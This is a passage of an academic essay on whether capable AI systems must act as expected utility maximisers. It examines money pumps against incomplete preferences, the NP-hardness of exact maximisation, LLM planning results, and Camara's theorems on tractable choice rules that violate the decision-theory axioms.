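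A rule that made the agent prefer every such gamble would, however, give it circular preferences. The agent would prefer a holiday to a coin toss between a holiday less £10 and a bicycle plus £10, and would prefer that toss to a bicycle. It would also prefer a bicycle to a toss between a bicycle less £10 and a holiday plus £10, and would prefer this second toss to a holiday. The rule would therefore expose the agent to a money pump, but without it the agent will sometimes pass up a swap it could never have regretted.

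### Circles and transitivity

The fruit pump shows only that circular preferences are exploitable, but transitivity also rules out some preferences that aren't circular. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee and coffee to water, but be indifferent between tea and water. A trader can exploit these preferences too. The drinker starts with water, pays a penny for coffee and another for tea, then trades the tea for water plus a penny, because the added penny makes that option better than the tea. The drinker has water again and is a penny poorer.

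If the drinker can't rank tea against water, a penny may not be enough to make them prefer one to the other, so this money pump may fail. The trader could instead offer a free choice between the two and, if the drinker takes water, sell them coffee for a penny and then tea for another. But a drinker who foresees this will take the tea at once. They would even pay a penny for it to avoid paying two later, although they might have taken the water if no further trades were coming. Paying to have fewer options is odd, but it isn't a sure loss. Thornley's policy would still stop a drinker without foresight from buying back the tea, but only by making them keep the water when they would rather pay a penny for coffee.

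These pumps support a weaker condition than transitivity, called Suzumura consistency. It forbids any cycle of options in which each is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. This excludes the drinker who is indifferent between tea and water but allows the one who can't rank them. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, and that Suzumura consistency is enough. It is also enough for Petersen's proofs.

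### Whether the gaps would close

An agent with gaps in its preferences might be safe from sure losses and still do better by filling those gaps. Wentworth and Lorell argue this with an example in which John and David share a pizza. They get random offers to swap it for another, and either can veto a swap. John gets 3 units of utility from pepperoni, 2 from mushroom and 1 from anchovy, while David gets 3 from anchovy, 2 from pepperoni and 1 from mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either, so they refuse to move from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni.

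They could agree to stop vetoing both moves. Suppose this would turn five mushroom pizzas into anchovy and 15 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. David would gain 10 units and lose 15, so he would refuse. But they could draw lots at the start, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of one in three. On average, five mushroom pizzas would then become anchovy and five anchovy pizzas would become pepperoni. The amount of anchovy would stay the same, and five mushroom pizzas would in effect become pepperoni. Each man would expect to gain five units. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with preferences like the pair's has an incentive to complete them.

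Thornley replies that the gain comes from the veto rule, under which the pair never look past the next swap. An agent using the Caprice Rule would accept anchovy when it could see pepperoni coming, so it would already have the gain. If it couldn't see that far ahead, it wouldn't know it had missed anything and would have no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their traders are oddly short-sighted when they trade and far-sighted when they sign contracts. They suggest that this fits cases where a designer or training process sets the preferences beforehand.

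That version is the one that matters for Bales's question, because optimisation pressure can act on a system from outside. Thornley accepts that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid. But filling a gap in a system's preferences helps only if the offers it meets tend to favour one option. Imagine a short-sighted system choosing between a bicycle and a holiday in one of two markets. In the first, a dealer will later exchange any holiday for a bicycle plus £10, so taking the bicycle is a mistake. In the second, the dealer will exchange any bicycle for a holiday plus £10, so taking the holiday is a mistake. If the markets are equally likely, the system errs half the time whatever it prefers. If the first has a 60% chance, always taking the holiday reduces the errors to 40%, while looking ahead would remove them entirely.

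Training that rewards results would therefore favour foresight at least as much as complete preferences, and a system with more foresight has less to gain from completing its preferences. The gaps in its preferences could still close for other reasons. Thornley concedes that an agent may have no motive to preserve them, because a new preference between a bicycle and a holiday would never lead it to act against its current preferences.

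### Predicting an agent with gaps

Bales suspects that the completeness pump succeeds for his purposes. He wants to model how AI systems behave, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether they will actually decide by maximising expected utility. He doesn't develop this suspicion, but Wentworth's objection to Petersen's rule suggests a way to defend it. On Wentworth's reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. An observer who watched it choose the holiday and refuse every later offer could describe it as an expected utility maximiser that likes holidays.

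In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen replies that the description fails at the next choice. Offered a bicycle, a bicycle plus £10 and a holiday, the agent may take the holiday today and the bicycle plus £10 tomorrow. If it were indifferent between those two, it would prefer the holiday to the plain bicycle, but it is just as undecided between them. Petersen also proves that some sets of options stay unranked however many choices the agent faces, even when it keeps meeting options it had never considered. So a utility function may describe one run of a system once it is under way, but it is a poor guide to what a thousand fresh copies will do. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and propose building tool-like systems whose preferences are locally consistent but fit no utility function.

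Bales may be right about some systems. A system that keeps no record, can't look ahead and meets a predictable mix of offers would gain from complete preferences, and training could supply them. For a system that plans and remembers, the threat of sure loss is a reason to avoid cyclic preferences among the things it trades, but little reason to rank everything else. The earlier estimate valued protection at £3,000. For a system that plans and remembers, strict maximisation would add little of that beyond what a trader could take by playing one copy of the system off against another.

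## The computing cost of exact maximisation

If strict maximisation adds only a little protection, even a modest drawback could outweigh that benefit. One drawback Bales lists is the computation required. To choose as an expected utility maximiser would in every possible case, a system has to find the best option every time, and for many ordinary problems no known method always does this in a reasonable time.

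### How the possibilities multiply

The formula for expected utility is a sum over every state of the world. If a system describes the world with *n* yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining or whether a road is open, there are 2ⁿ states, because each new feature doubles the number. Ten features give 1,024 states, 30 give about a billion, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer evaluating a billion states a second would need about a second for 30 features and more than 36 years for 60.

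An ordinary investment problem can reach such numbers. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, imagine an investor who must pick three of ten securities. Each will pay either $1 or nothing, with equal chances. In each of 30 periods, the investor gets a good or bad signal about each security, and each signal is right 70% of the time. These 300 signals have 2³⁰⁰ possible histories.

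The investor can still solve this problem by hand. If the securities are independent, only the number of good and bad signals for each one matters. Each good signal multiplies the odds that a security will pay by 7/3, and each bad signal divides them by 7/3. After 18 good signals and 12 bad ones, the odds are (7/3)⁶, or about 161 to 1 in favour. The investor can pick the three securities with the most good signals without considering the 2³⁰⁰ histories. A large number of states makes a problem hard only if there is no such shortcut.

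Bossaerts and colleagues contrast this with a packing problem, in which nothing is uncertain. There are ten items, and the aim is to choose the most valuable selection that weighs no more than 265 in total.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

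The obvious method, called "greedy", is to take the items with the most value for their weight until nothing else fits. It picks A, B, C, D and E, which are worth 322 and leave 42 of the weight limit unused. The best selection is B, E and H, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. A computer can find it by trying all 1,024 selections, but trying every selection from 60 items would again take more than 36 years, and each further item would double the time.

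Bossaerts and colleagues also think that the completeness axiom demands too much by itself. They calculate that ranking the 1,024 baskets that can be made from ten goods could take over 102 million comparisons. Their figure is too high, because 1,024 baskets form 523,776 pairs, and an agent with transitive preferences could sort them with about 10,000 comparisons. But the number of baskets doubles with each extra good, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 goods.

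### What an NP-hardness proof shows

A problem is tractable if some method solves every case of size *n* in at most *k* · *n*ᶜ steps, where *k* and *c* are fixed numbers. Such a method runs in polynomial time. When *n* is 60, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 3,600, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10¹⁸.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which someone shown a solution can check a "yes" in polynomial time. The question "Is there a selection worth at least 370 within the weight limit?" belongs to NP, because anyone shown B, E and H can check them by adding up their values and weights. Finding a selection seems much harder than checking one. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

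An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a parent who has a difficult schedule to arrange and a child colouring a map with three crayons so that no neighbouring areas match. Suppose the parent can quickly turn any scheduling problem into a map and then read the answer off the child's colouring. If the child could colour every map quickly, the parent could solve every scheduling problem quickly. Scheduling is NP-hard, so colouring maps must be too. Finding the best selection to pack is also NP-hard.

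If P and NP differ, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but many individual cases may be easy. For example, packing 100 items is trivial if they all fit. A method could also be quick on nearly every case that comes up in practice and slow only on a few unusual ones. According to Bossaerts and colleagues, the hardest cases of several well-known problems fall within a narrow range of certain measurements. Researchers know little about where everyday cases fall, though many of those they have studied are highly complex.

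People fail more often on harder problems. Bossaerts and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had five minutes to solve packing problems with 10 to 12 items. The researchers graded each problem by how many items a person would have to place correctly before the greedy method could complete the best selection. The problem above has a grade of three, because someone who places only two of B, E and H before switching to the greedy method will add A. About 77% of participants solved the problems with a grade of zero, and about 7% solved those with a grade of four, although they put more effort into the harder ones. In *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, a review of two decades of such research, Bossaerts concludes that people don't handle the uncertainty this difficulty creates in the way rational decision theory prescribes. A computer can handle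 more items than a person, but the difficulty grows in the same way for it.

### Behaving as if the problem were solved

The forecast about AI is only that capable systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. Robert, the hospital administrator, never calculates a price for a life, and perhaps an AI system could skip the calculations too. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defend rational models of the human mind by arguing that people may behave optimally without working out what is optimal, just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics.

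Bossaerts and colleagues call this "a false defense". An agent that always packs the best selection has solved the packing problem, however it did so. So if no method can solve the problem quickly, no agent can always behave as if it had solved it quickly. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues examine five possible meanings of "as if" and argue that none of them avoids the difficulty.

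An agent might avoid computing if physics produced the right behaviour directly, but this would not help AI systems, which run on computers. Some researchers have claimed that soap bubbles solve an NP-hard problem about connecting points with the shortest network of lines, and that proteins solve another when they fold. Neither claim has held up, and van Rooij and colleagues know of no physical system, including quantum computers, that can do such a thing.

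NP-hardness is a property of the problem, so it limits every method of solving it, including methods not yet invented. The limit therefore applies even if the computing is implicit, spread across a neural network that contains no explicit utilities or probabilities. Such a network can answer quickly and well only for some of the possible inputs.

Evolution or learning might also have done the computation beforehand. If they only determined what kind of behaviour would be best, the agent still has to find the best option in each new case. If they stored every answer, the agent could look it up. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that this might avoid the problem, but reply that people can understand an unlimited number of new sentences, and evolution can't have stored a response to each. Training can't store every answer for an AI system either, because a table covering 2³⁰⁰ states would have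 far more entries than any model has parameters.

Heuristics, or rules of thumb, are quick enough, but an agent that follows one doesn't behave like a maximiser, so we need to know its rule to predict what it will do. The greedy packer, for example, takes items worth 322 when a maximiser would take items worth 375. Van Rooij and colleagues add that a quick rule must give the wrong answer in infinitely many cases, because otherwise the problem would be tractable.

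The last and most promising of the five readings is that the agent approximates the best answer, with a guaranteed limit on its error. However, computing an approximate answer can be as hard as computing an exact one.

An agent with strange enough beliefs could maximise expected utility without all this computation. The greedy packer would do so if it believed that the five items it leaves out, F to J, were worthless. The computation becomes necessary once we require the agent's beliefs to fit its evidence, which is one of the limits the forecast needs anyway.

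### Whether training could do the hard part

Rich and colleagues looked more closely at the idea that evolution equipped people to make good decisions quickly. They considered three theories, in which people use rules that trade accuracy against computation, a toolbox of simple heuristics, or many specialised modules. In each theory, evolution has to find the right shortcuts.

They treated this as a search problem. Given a set of situations, a set of actions, and a score for how well the actions suit each situation, evolution must find a quick decision-maker with a high enough average score. They proved that this search is NP-hard for all three theories. Their definition covers agents that only need to do well enough, so the problem remains hard even when the standard is lowered from "best" to "good".

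Finding an expected utility maximiser, on the other hand, is easy. A short program can list every action and every state, calculate each action's expected utility and pick the highest, and evolution would only have to find that program. But the program would take an astronomical time to make most of its decisions. The ease of finding it therefore doesn't support the forecast about AI, because developers won't keep a system that takes 36 years to work out how to pack a van.

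Like evolution, training searches for a program that does well across many situations. Rich and colleagues say their result applies to any randomised search, whether or not it has a goal. So if the usual conjectures hold, we can't rely on any training method to find a good, quick decision-maker for every environment where one exists.

Developers only need good results on the tasks they care about, and when training fails they can change the data, the architecture or the task. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly", in that it tends to present tasks that can be solved. The success of current AI suggests that the world is friendly enough for training to produce very capable systems. That success is not evidence that training produces exact maximisers, and a trained system still has to compute its answer to each new problem in the time it has. The result by Rich and colleagues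 therefore counts much more against exact maximisation in AI systems than against capability.

### Coarser descriptions and approximate answers

Bales accepts that the computation required is a real drawback but thinks rejecting the forecast for this reason alone would be an overreaction. One of his replies is that maximising becomes tractable if the system describes states and actions coarsely enough.

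In the packing problem, if the system groups the items into five pairs, A with B, C with D and so on, and considers only whole pairs, it has 32 selections to check instead of 1,024. The best of these is C, D, G and H, worth 355, which is 5% less than the true best. With 60 items in 30 pairs, the search would take about a second instead of 36 years. However, the number of selections still doubles for every two items added, so to stay fast as the number of items grows, the system has to use larger and larger groups.

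A coarse description can also hide losses. If a system records only "apple", it will repeatedly trade a fresh apple for a stale one plus a penny. By its own description it gains a penny each time and violates none of the axioms, but its owners end up with stale apples. Somebody also has to decide which differences to ignore. Bossaerts and colleagues warn that an agent that has to choose its own description as part of each decision could easily fall into an infinite regress. For an AI system, designers or training would probably settle most of this in advance, and could get it wrong.

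Bales also replies that there may be tractable ways to approximate maximisation, in which case expected utility theory would still be a good, if imperfect, model of the system. Whether this is true depends on what "approximate" means. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij distinguish an answer that is nearly as good as the best, an answer that resembles the best, and an answer that is probably the best. An answer can meet one of these standards but not another. Items A, C, F, G and I are worth 360, or 96% of the maximum, but none of them is in the best selection. Items E and H are two of the three items in the best selection, but together they are worth only 234.

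An observer who knows that a system gets within 4% of the maximum can predict how successful it will be, but may have no idea which items it will pack. This knowledge is enough to forecast that capable systems will be effective. To predict a system's choices, as Bales wants to, the observer usually needs those choices to resemble the best ones.

Finding even a near-optimal option can be intractable. For packing problems, polynomial-time methods can get within any chosen margin of the best value. But if P and NP differ, no such method can guarantee a good approximation to the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. Probabilities can also be hard to compute. Van Rooij and colleagues cite proofs that calculating exact probabilities in a network of connected variables is NP-hard, and that approximating them is no easier. They conclude that intractable problems usually can't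 be approximated tractably, so anyone who relies on such an approximation has to show that it is possible for their problem.

Drawing random samples is a popular way to approximate an answer, and it works well if a large majority of samples agree. Suppose a system chooses between two explanations by majority vote. If 90% of samples favour the right one, five samples will give the wrong majority less than 1% of the time. If only 51% do, the system needs about 14,000 samples to be as reliable. In the type of problem that Kwisthout and van Rooij study, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of unobserved variables. They prove that sampling is tractable if the variables have few possible values and mostly local connections, and if the unobserved ones rarely change the answer. They ask anyone who claims that an approximation is tractable to define it, name the features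 of real situations that make it tractable, prove that those features are enough, and give evidence that real situations have them. Bales suggests that tractable approximations may exist, but does none of this for AI.

Small errors can also add up, even when each choice is close to optimal. Suppose a system accepts any offer within 1% of the best available. A trader could offer it 100 successive swaps, each worth 1% less than what it holds, and leave it with about 37% of what it started with. The system could avoid this by refusing every swap that isn't an improvement. The economist Modibo Camara has also proved that an agent with limited computing power can sometimes do better by violating the expected utility axioms, so the best feasible approximation doesn't have to satisfy them.

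### Restricting the situations

Van Rooij and colleagues would keep rational models but limit the situations they cover. Birds fly well in ordinary air but not in a violent enough storm, so a theory of bird flight needs to describe normal conditions as well as wings. Likewise, a researcher who finds that a model of behaviour is intractable should look for limits on the situations the agent normally meets and check whether the problem is tractable within them. If no plausible limits make it tractable, the researcher has to change the model.

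Packing is tractable, for example, if the weights and the limit are whole numbers of modest size. The system can fill in a table with a row for each item and a column for each weight up to the limit. Each entry records the best value it can reach within that weight using the items considered so far. The ten-item problem needs about 2,650 entries. With 100 items and a limit of 10,000, a million entries are enough, even though there are about 10³⁰ possible selections. If the limit has 30 digits, the table is too large to fill in.

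An agent that solves every case within such limits behaves within them as if it maximised expected utility. Outside them, its choices must differ from a maximiser's in infinitely many cases. Bales similarly suggests that AI systems might act as maximisers only in the situations they are most likely to meet, or where exploitation is most likely. He expects the resemblance to be closest in environments similar to those used in training, because that is where optimisation pressure is applied. This is a more plausible forecast, but it gives up strict maximisation.

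Adversaries make the limits matter more, because they can choose cases outside them. Someone could multiply two very large prime numbers and offer bets on the last digit of the smaller one. The answer follows from the product, so an agent with perfectly consistent beliefs would know it, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find it in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough. The person offering the bets already knows it, having chosen the primes. The system can protect itself by declining to bet, which takes almost no computation. A developer looking for the best program for a given machine (bounded optimality) would presumably choose one that declines such bets.

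### Planning in current AI systems

Recent tests of language models show that restricting a planning problem can make the shortest plan much easier to find. In Blocksworld, a standard test, the system has to rearrange towers of blocks, and finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in general. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) mostly used versions with no more than one wanted block in each starting tower, so the system can uncover each wanted block separately. Removing a block that is in the way takes two actions, and so does stacking each wanted block after the first. If two wanted blocks have seven and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions.

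Google's Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for some problems with over 100 wanted blocks. LAMA, a general-purpose planning program, failed or produced increasingly long plans on problems with more than about 25. Gemini used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, so its token use grew with the length of the plan rather than the number of possible plans. This is impressive for a general-purpose model, but a short program written for these problems could do the same.

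When Bohnet and colleagues put two wanted blocks in each tower, so that the system could no longer treat them separately, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, about the same share as in the simpler version. But the share it solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary. The 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that Gemini either plans optimally or fails in the simpler version, since most of its solutions there were not optimal.

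Other studies find that performance falls as problems grow. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which models trained to reason beat other models on moderately complex problems, but both kinds failed at similar levels as complexity increased. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses tests on three NP-hard problems, in which a greedy rule matched or beat most of the models. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote code for an optimisation program, it beat the rule at packing and at planning a salesman's route. Current models are much stronger, but a system that hands its problem to another program doesn't escape NP-hardness, because that program has to solve the same problem.

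*Hallucination Stations* (2025) argues that the way language models work limits how much computation they can do on a prompt of a given length, so they can't correctly carry out or check tasks that need more. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) points out that searching for a plan is often infeasible in a single pass through the model. These limits apply to a single pass, but a system that writes out intermediate steps or runs other software can compute for longer, as Gemini did.

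Many planning failures have simpler causes than computational hardness. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) finds little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures make language models competent planners. Most failed attempts ended when the agent tried an action that was impossible at that point, and agents changed their surroundings far more often than they inspected them. Developers could fix such mistakes without getting close to the limits set by NP-hardness.

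Heylighen (2026) goes much further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that the explosion of possibilities makes any realistic utility function physically uncomputable, and that AI systems with different goals therefore won't converge on seeking the same means, such as resources. But a utility function can be easy to compute even when the best action is not. Counting chess wins is simple, and chess programs win games without examining every possible continuation. These programs usually play better with more computing power, so a system that can only approximate the best action may have a reason to seek that resource.

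## When a limited agent does better by breaking the axioms

A system that can't always find the best option might still satisfy all four axioms by exactly maximising a simpler utility function, one whose maximum is easy to find in every case. How well this works depends on how much the system loses, measured by the goal it was built for. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proved that for many goals the loss can be almost total. As the number of decisions grows, every fast method that satisfies the axioms will sometimes achieve almost none of what was possible, while some fast method that violates them always achieves at least half. The proof depends on unproved conjectures and concerns worst cases, but it is the most exact argument that consistency can do more harm than good.

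### Many decisions at once

An investor with *n* assets makes *n* decisions, which result in a list of incomes, x = (x1, …, xn). The incomes are uncertain, so the investor is choosing a list of random quantities, X = (X1, …, Xn). Camara focuses on the simplest case, a "product menu", in which the investor can decide about each asset independently of the others. With 60 assets and two options for each, the menu has only 120 entries but contains 2⁶⁰ combinations. Unlike the packing problem, which was hard because of its weight limit, this problem has no limit or budget, and the difficulty comes entirely from how the uncertain incomes combine.

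A choice rule specifies what the agent would choose from every menu it might face, including all product menus and all menus of two options. The rule satisfies the axioms if there is some continuous utility function *u* such that its choice from any menu *M* is always

c(*M*) = the X in *M* with the highest E[u(X)]

where E means the expected value. This is the "as if" reading again.

The rule is tractable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can produce its choices in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. This restricts the whole rule rather than any single choice, because a machine could store the best answer for one particular menu. Economists sometimes object that people aren't Turing machines, though this objection hardly applies to AI systems. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* (2023) that the results need only the weaker assumption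 that people can't quickly solve problems thought to be fundamentally hard.

### What a fast maximiser can care about

Theorem 1 covers utility functions that are symmetric, meaning that it makes no difference which asset an income comes from. If P and NP differ, a tractable rule that satisfies the axioms must then have a utility function of the form

u(x) = u1(x1) + u2(x2) + … + un(xn)

In such a sum, an extra pound from one asset is worth the same whatever the other assets pay. For an investor who cares only about total income, an extra pound must therefore be worth the same however much they already have. This investor is indifferent to risk and values a coin toss for £100 exactly as much as a certain £50. So an investor who cares about total income and dislikes risk can't be a tractable maximiser.

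The proof turns a problem already known to be NP-hard into an investment choice. A host has to decide, for each of many dishes, whether to serve it. Each guest has two wishes, such as "serve fish" or "leave out the nuts", and is satisfied if at least one is granted. Finding the menu that satisfies the most guests is NP-hard. This becomes an investment choice if one guest is drawn at random and each of the host's decisions pays £1 if it grants one of that guest's wishes and nothing otherwise. If the host's utility is the largest of these payments, granting the guest's second wish adds nothing, so the host's expected utility is the share of guests who are satisfied. A host who could maximise expected utility quickly in every case could therefore find the best menu quickly in every case. Camara extends this construction, and a version about satisfying as few guests as possible, to every symmetric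 utility function that isn't a sum.

If the agent values a combination of options as the sum of their separate values, it can make each decision separately. The investor with 60 assets evaluates 120 options instead of 2⁶⁰ combinations. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) defines it as replacing the risk from each source with the certain amount the agent finds equally good, without looking at the risks from other sources. The agent therefore can't notice that two investments will fail in the same year.

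### Sunscreen and winter coats

Decisions are often not interchangeable, and then a fast maximiser has more freedom. One of Camara's examples is a consumer who chooses where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat. Sunscreen and coats don't affect each other's usefulness directly. But if the shops have no sunscreen, she may decide against living somewhere hot, and then she needs a coat. With x1 for location, x2 for sunscreen and x3 for coats, her utility function is

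u(x) = u2(x1, x2) + u3(x1, x3)

The value of both products depends on where she lives, so this isn't a sum of three separate terms. She can still maximise it quickly by working out, for each city, the best amount of sunscreen and, separately, the best choice of coat, and then comparing the cities. With ten cities and 20 products that she may or may not buy, this means making 400 evaluations and comparing ten totals, instead of searching through about 10.5 million combinations. Camara calls the general method dynamic choice bracketing.

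It works as long as the decisions aren't too entangled. To measure this, draw a dot for each decision, and a line between two dots if the utility function can't be split into one part that ignores the first decision and another that ignores the second. Location has a line to sunscreen and a line to coats, but sunscreen and coats have none between them. Then delete dots, or merge two that share a line, to get the largest possible set of dots in which every pair shares a line. The number of dots in that set is the Hadwiger number. For cereal, milk and jam, each of which affects the value of the other two, it is 3. For the consumer it is 2. (Camara gives 1 for an example of this shape, apparently by a slip, since two dots with a line between them already form such a set.)

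A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. At exactly that rate, going from a thousand decisions to a million only doubles the number. According to Theorem 2, any tractable rule that satisfies the axioms has a Hadwiger separable utility function. Theorem 3 is a partial converse. If the function is Hadwiger separable and easy to compute, there is a tractable way to maximise it on product menus.

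Both theorems allow the machine a limited amount of information, prepared in advance for each menu size. In an AI system, this information could be whatever the system learned in training, so training doesn't by itself remove the restriction.

The extra freedom doesn't help the investor. If only total income matters, either every pair of assets has a line between them or none does, and the investor is back to using a simple sum and being indifferent to risk.

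### Four bets on a die

Suppose, then, that an investor's true objective is the square root of total income:

V(x) = √(x1 + x2 + … + xn)

More money is always better, but each extra pound matters less. Maximising the expected value of V exactly is intractable. The investor can use a tractable rule that satisfies the axioms by maximising some other function *u*, or a tractable rule that doesn't satisfy them. To compare the two, Camara uses the share of the best possible result that a rule guarantees. A rule guarantees a share *r* if, on every product menu *M* with *n* decisions,

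E[V(c(*M*))] ≥ r × (the highest E[V(X)] available in *M*)

By Theorem 4, for some objectives, including this one, the share of the best result guaranteed by any tractable rule that satisfies the axioms falls towards zero as *n* grows. Yet there is a tractable rule that violates the axioms and guarantees at least half for every *n*. Camara calls this a trilemma because, for these objectives, a rule can have any two of the following properties but not all three: being tractable, satisfying the axioms, and guaranteeing a fixed share of the best result.

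A small version of the menu in his proof uses one die and four bets, numbered 1 to 4. Each bet comes in two versions. The "own" version pays £1 if the die shows the bet's number. The "shared" version of every bet pays £1 if the die shows 5 or 6.

Considered alone, a shared version is better because it pays on two faces instead of one. An agent that decides each bet separately therefore takes the shared version four times. It gets £4 if the die shows 5 or 6 and nothing otherwise, so its expected objective is 2/6 × √4, or about 0.67.

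The rival rule is called greedy. An agent following it takes the bets in order and picks the version of each that adds most to the expected objective, given its earlier picks, as if no more bets were coming. For the first bet it picks the shared version, which adds 2/6, while the own version would add 1/6. For the second, the shared version would raise the payment on a 5 or 6 from £1 to £2, adding 2/6 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.14. The own version adds 1/6, or about 0.17, so the agent picks the own version. It does the same for the third and fourth bets, for the same reason. It ends up with £1 on every face except 1 and an expected objective of 5/6, or about 0.83, which is the best possible.

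With four bets, bracketing gets 80% of the best result, which many people would accept. The gap between bracketing and the best result widens as the number of bets increases, if the die always has two more faces than there are bets.

| Number of bets | Expected objective with bracketing | Expected objective with the greedy rule | Bracketing as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 80% |
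| 16 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2% |

A more cautious utility function wouldn't help the bracketing agent. Each bet pays either £1 or nothing, so any agent that considers the bets separately and prefers £1 to nothing will choose the version that pays on two faces. Treating some decisions together, as the consumer does with her city and her coat, wouldn't help either. A Hadwiger separable function has so few lines between its dots that there is always a large group of decisions with no lines among them, and Camara builds the bets from that group.

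The greedy rule achieves at least half of the best possible result whenever the objective never falls as income rises and has diminishing returns. Each choice may lower the best final result the agent can still reach, but by no more than the choice adds. The option it displaced would have added no more at the time, and diminishing returns mean it would have added no more later. Over all the bets, these losses sum to the gap between the best result and the actual one. They are no larger than the choices' total gains, which make up the actual result, so the actual result is at least half of the best.

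### Which axiom gives way

The greedy rule violates continuity. Suppose an agent has two bets on one toss of a fair coin. For the first, it can choose 99p on heads or £1 on tails. The second pays £1 on tails. The greedy rule picks £1 on tails because it is a penny more. The agent then gets £2 on tails and nothing on heads, with an expected objective of about 0.71. If it had chosen the 99p, it would have got money either way, with an expected objective of almost 1.

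A thousandth of a penny would have had the same effect. The greedy rule compares results by the first bet and uses later bets only to break ties. If it is used to rank single options, it puts any chance of £1 from the first bet, even one in a million, above a certain £1 from the second. This breaks continuity, which requires that a small enough chance of the first £1 rank below a certain £1 from the second. A sensible system would not use the greedy rule for such a choice, because with only two options it can calculate the expected objective of both.

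Dropping continuity, as Bales suggested, would answer much of Camara's argument if the greedy rule were the best available, but Camara also describes rules that do better and fit the theory even less. For an agent that cares only about its largest payment, a partly random rule guarantees about 63% of the best result. An agent using this rule can choose differently from the same menu on different occasions, which no fixed ranking allows unless the options are tied.

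Another rule is to run both a consistent method and the greedy one, calculate the expected objective of each proposal, and take the better one. This never does worse than the consistent method, and it guarantees at least half of the best result. But its choices can depend on options it doesn't take. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 6 by the agent's objective. One method ranks C first, then A, then B, while the other ranks B first. If only A and B are available, the methods propose A and B, and the agent takes A. If C is also available, they propose C and B, so the agent takes B, even though it could still have A. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, and no single utility function can produce these choices, with or without continuity.

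### Whether a trader could profit

Violating continuity doesn't expose an agent to a sure loss, but the agent with two methods can be exploited if it follows them blindly. Suppose it holds B. A trader offers it A in exchange for B and a penny, and it accepts. The trader then offers it B or C in exchange for A. The two methods propose B and C, so the agent takes B. It now holds B again but has a penny less, and the trader can repeat the trades.

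To repair the rule, the agent can treat whatever it already holds as a third proposal. It will then refuse to swap A for B, because A is worth more. Every trade it accepts will raise its expected objective, so if its beliefs are consistent, no series of trades can leave it certain to be worse off than if it had refused them all. The check takes one more calculation for each offer, so the rule remains tractable, and the guarantee of one half still holds. The agent still isn't an EU maximiser, because its choices now depend on what it owns as well as on what is available, but it can't be pumped. This works in the model because the agent is given the probabilities in each menu. An agent that couldn't work out what an offer was worth would have to decline it.

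An agent that satisfies the axioms can still take a sure loss by the investor's objective. Suppose an agent has two accounts and the utility function √x1 + √x2. If it has £9 in the first account and nothing in the second, it will swap that for £4 in each, because its utility rises from 3 to 4, and the trader keeps £1. The agent accepts this because its utility function treats money in the two accounts as different goods, but by the investor's objective the trade is a sure loss. Among utility functions that simply add a term for each account, only those indifferent to risk avoid this, and they do badly on the die. Camara also cites experiments by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker in which many people considered gambles separately and, as a result, chose a combination plainly worse than another they could have had.

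### How far the result reaches

Theorem 1 needs only the conjecture that P and NP differ, which 88% of the theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed. Theorem 2 needs a much stronger conjecture, that a standard NP-hard problem in logic takes exponential time even with a crib sheet. Theorem 4 is stated under an intermediate conjecture, that crib sheets don't make NP-hard problems tractable, but its proof uses Theorem 2 and so depends on the strongest one. Using an earlier corollary from the same paper instead of Theorem 2 seems to fix this, since the guaranteed share still falls to zero, though perhaps more slowly than the proof claims.

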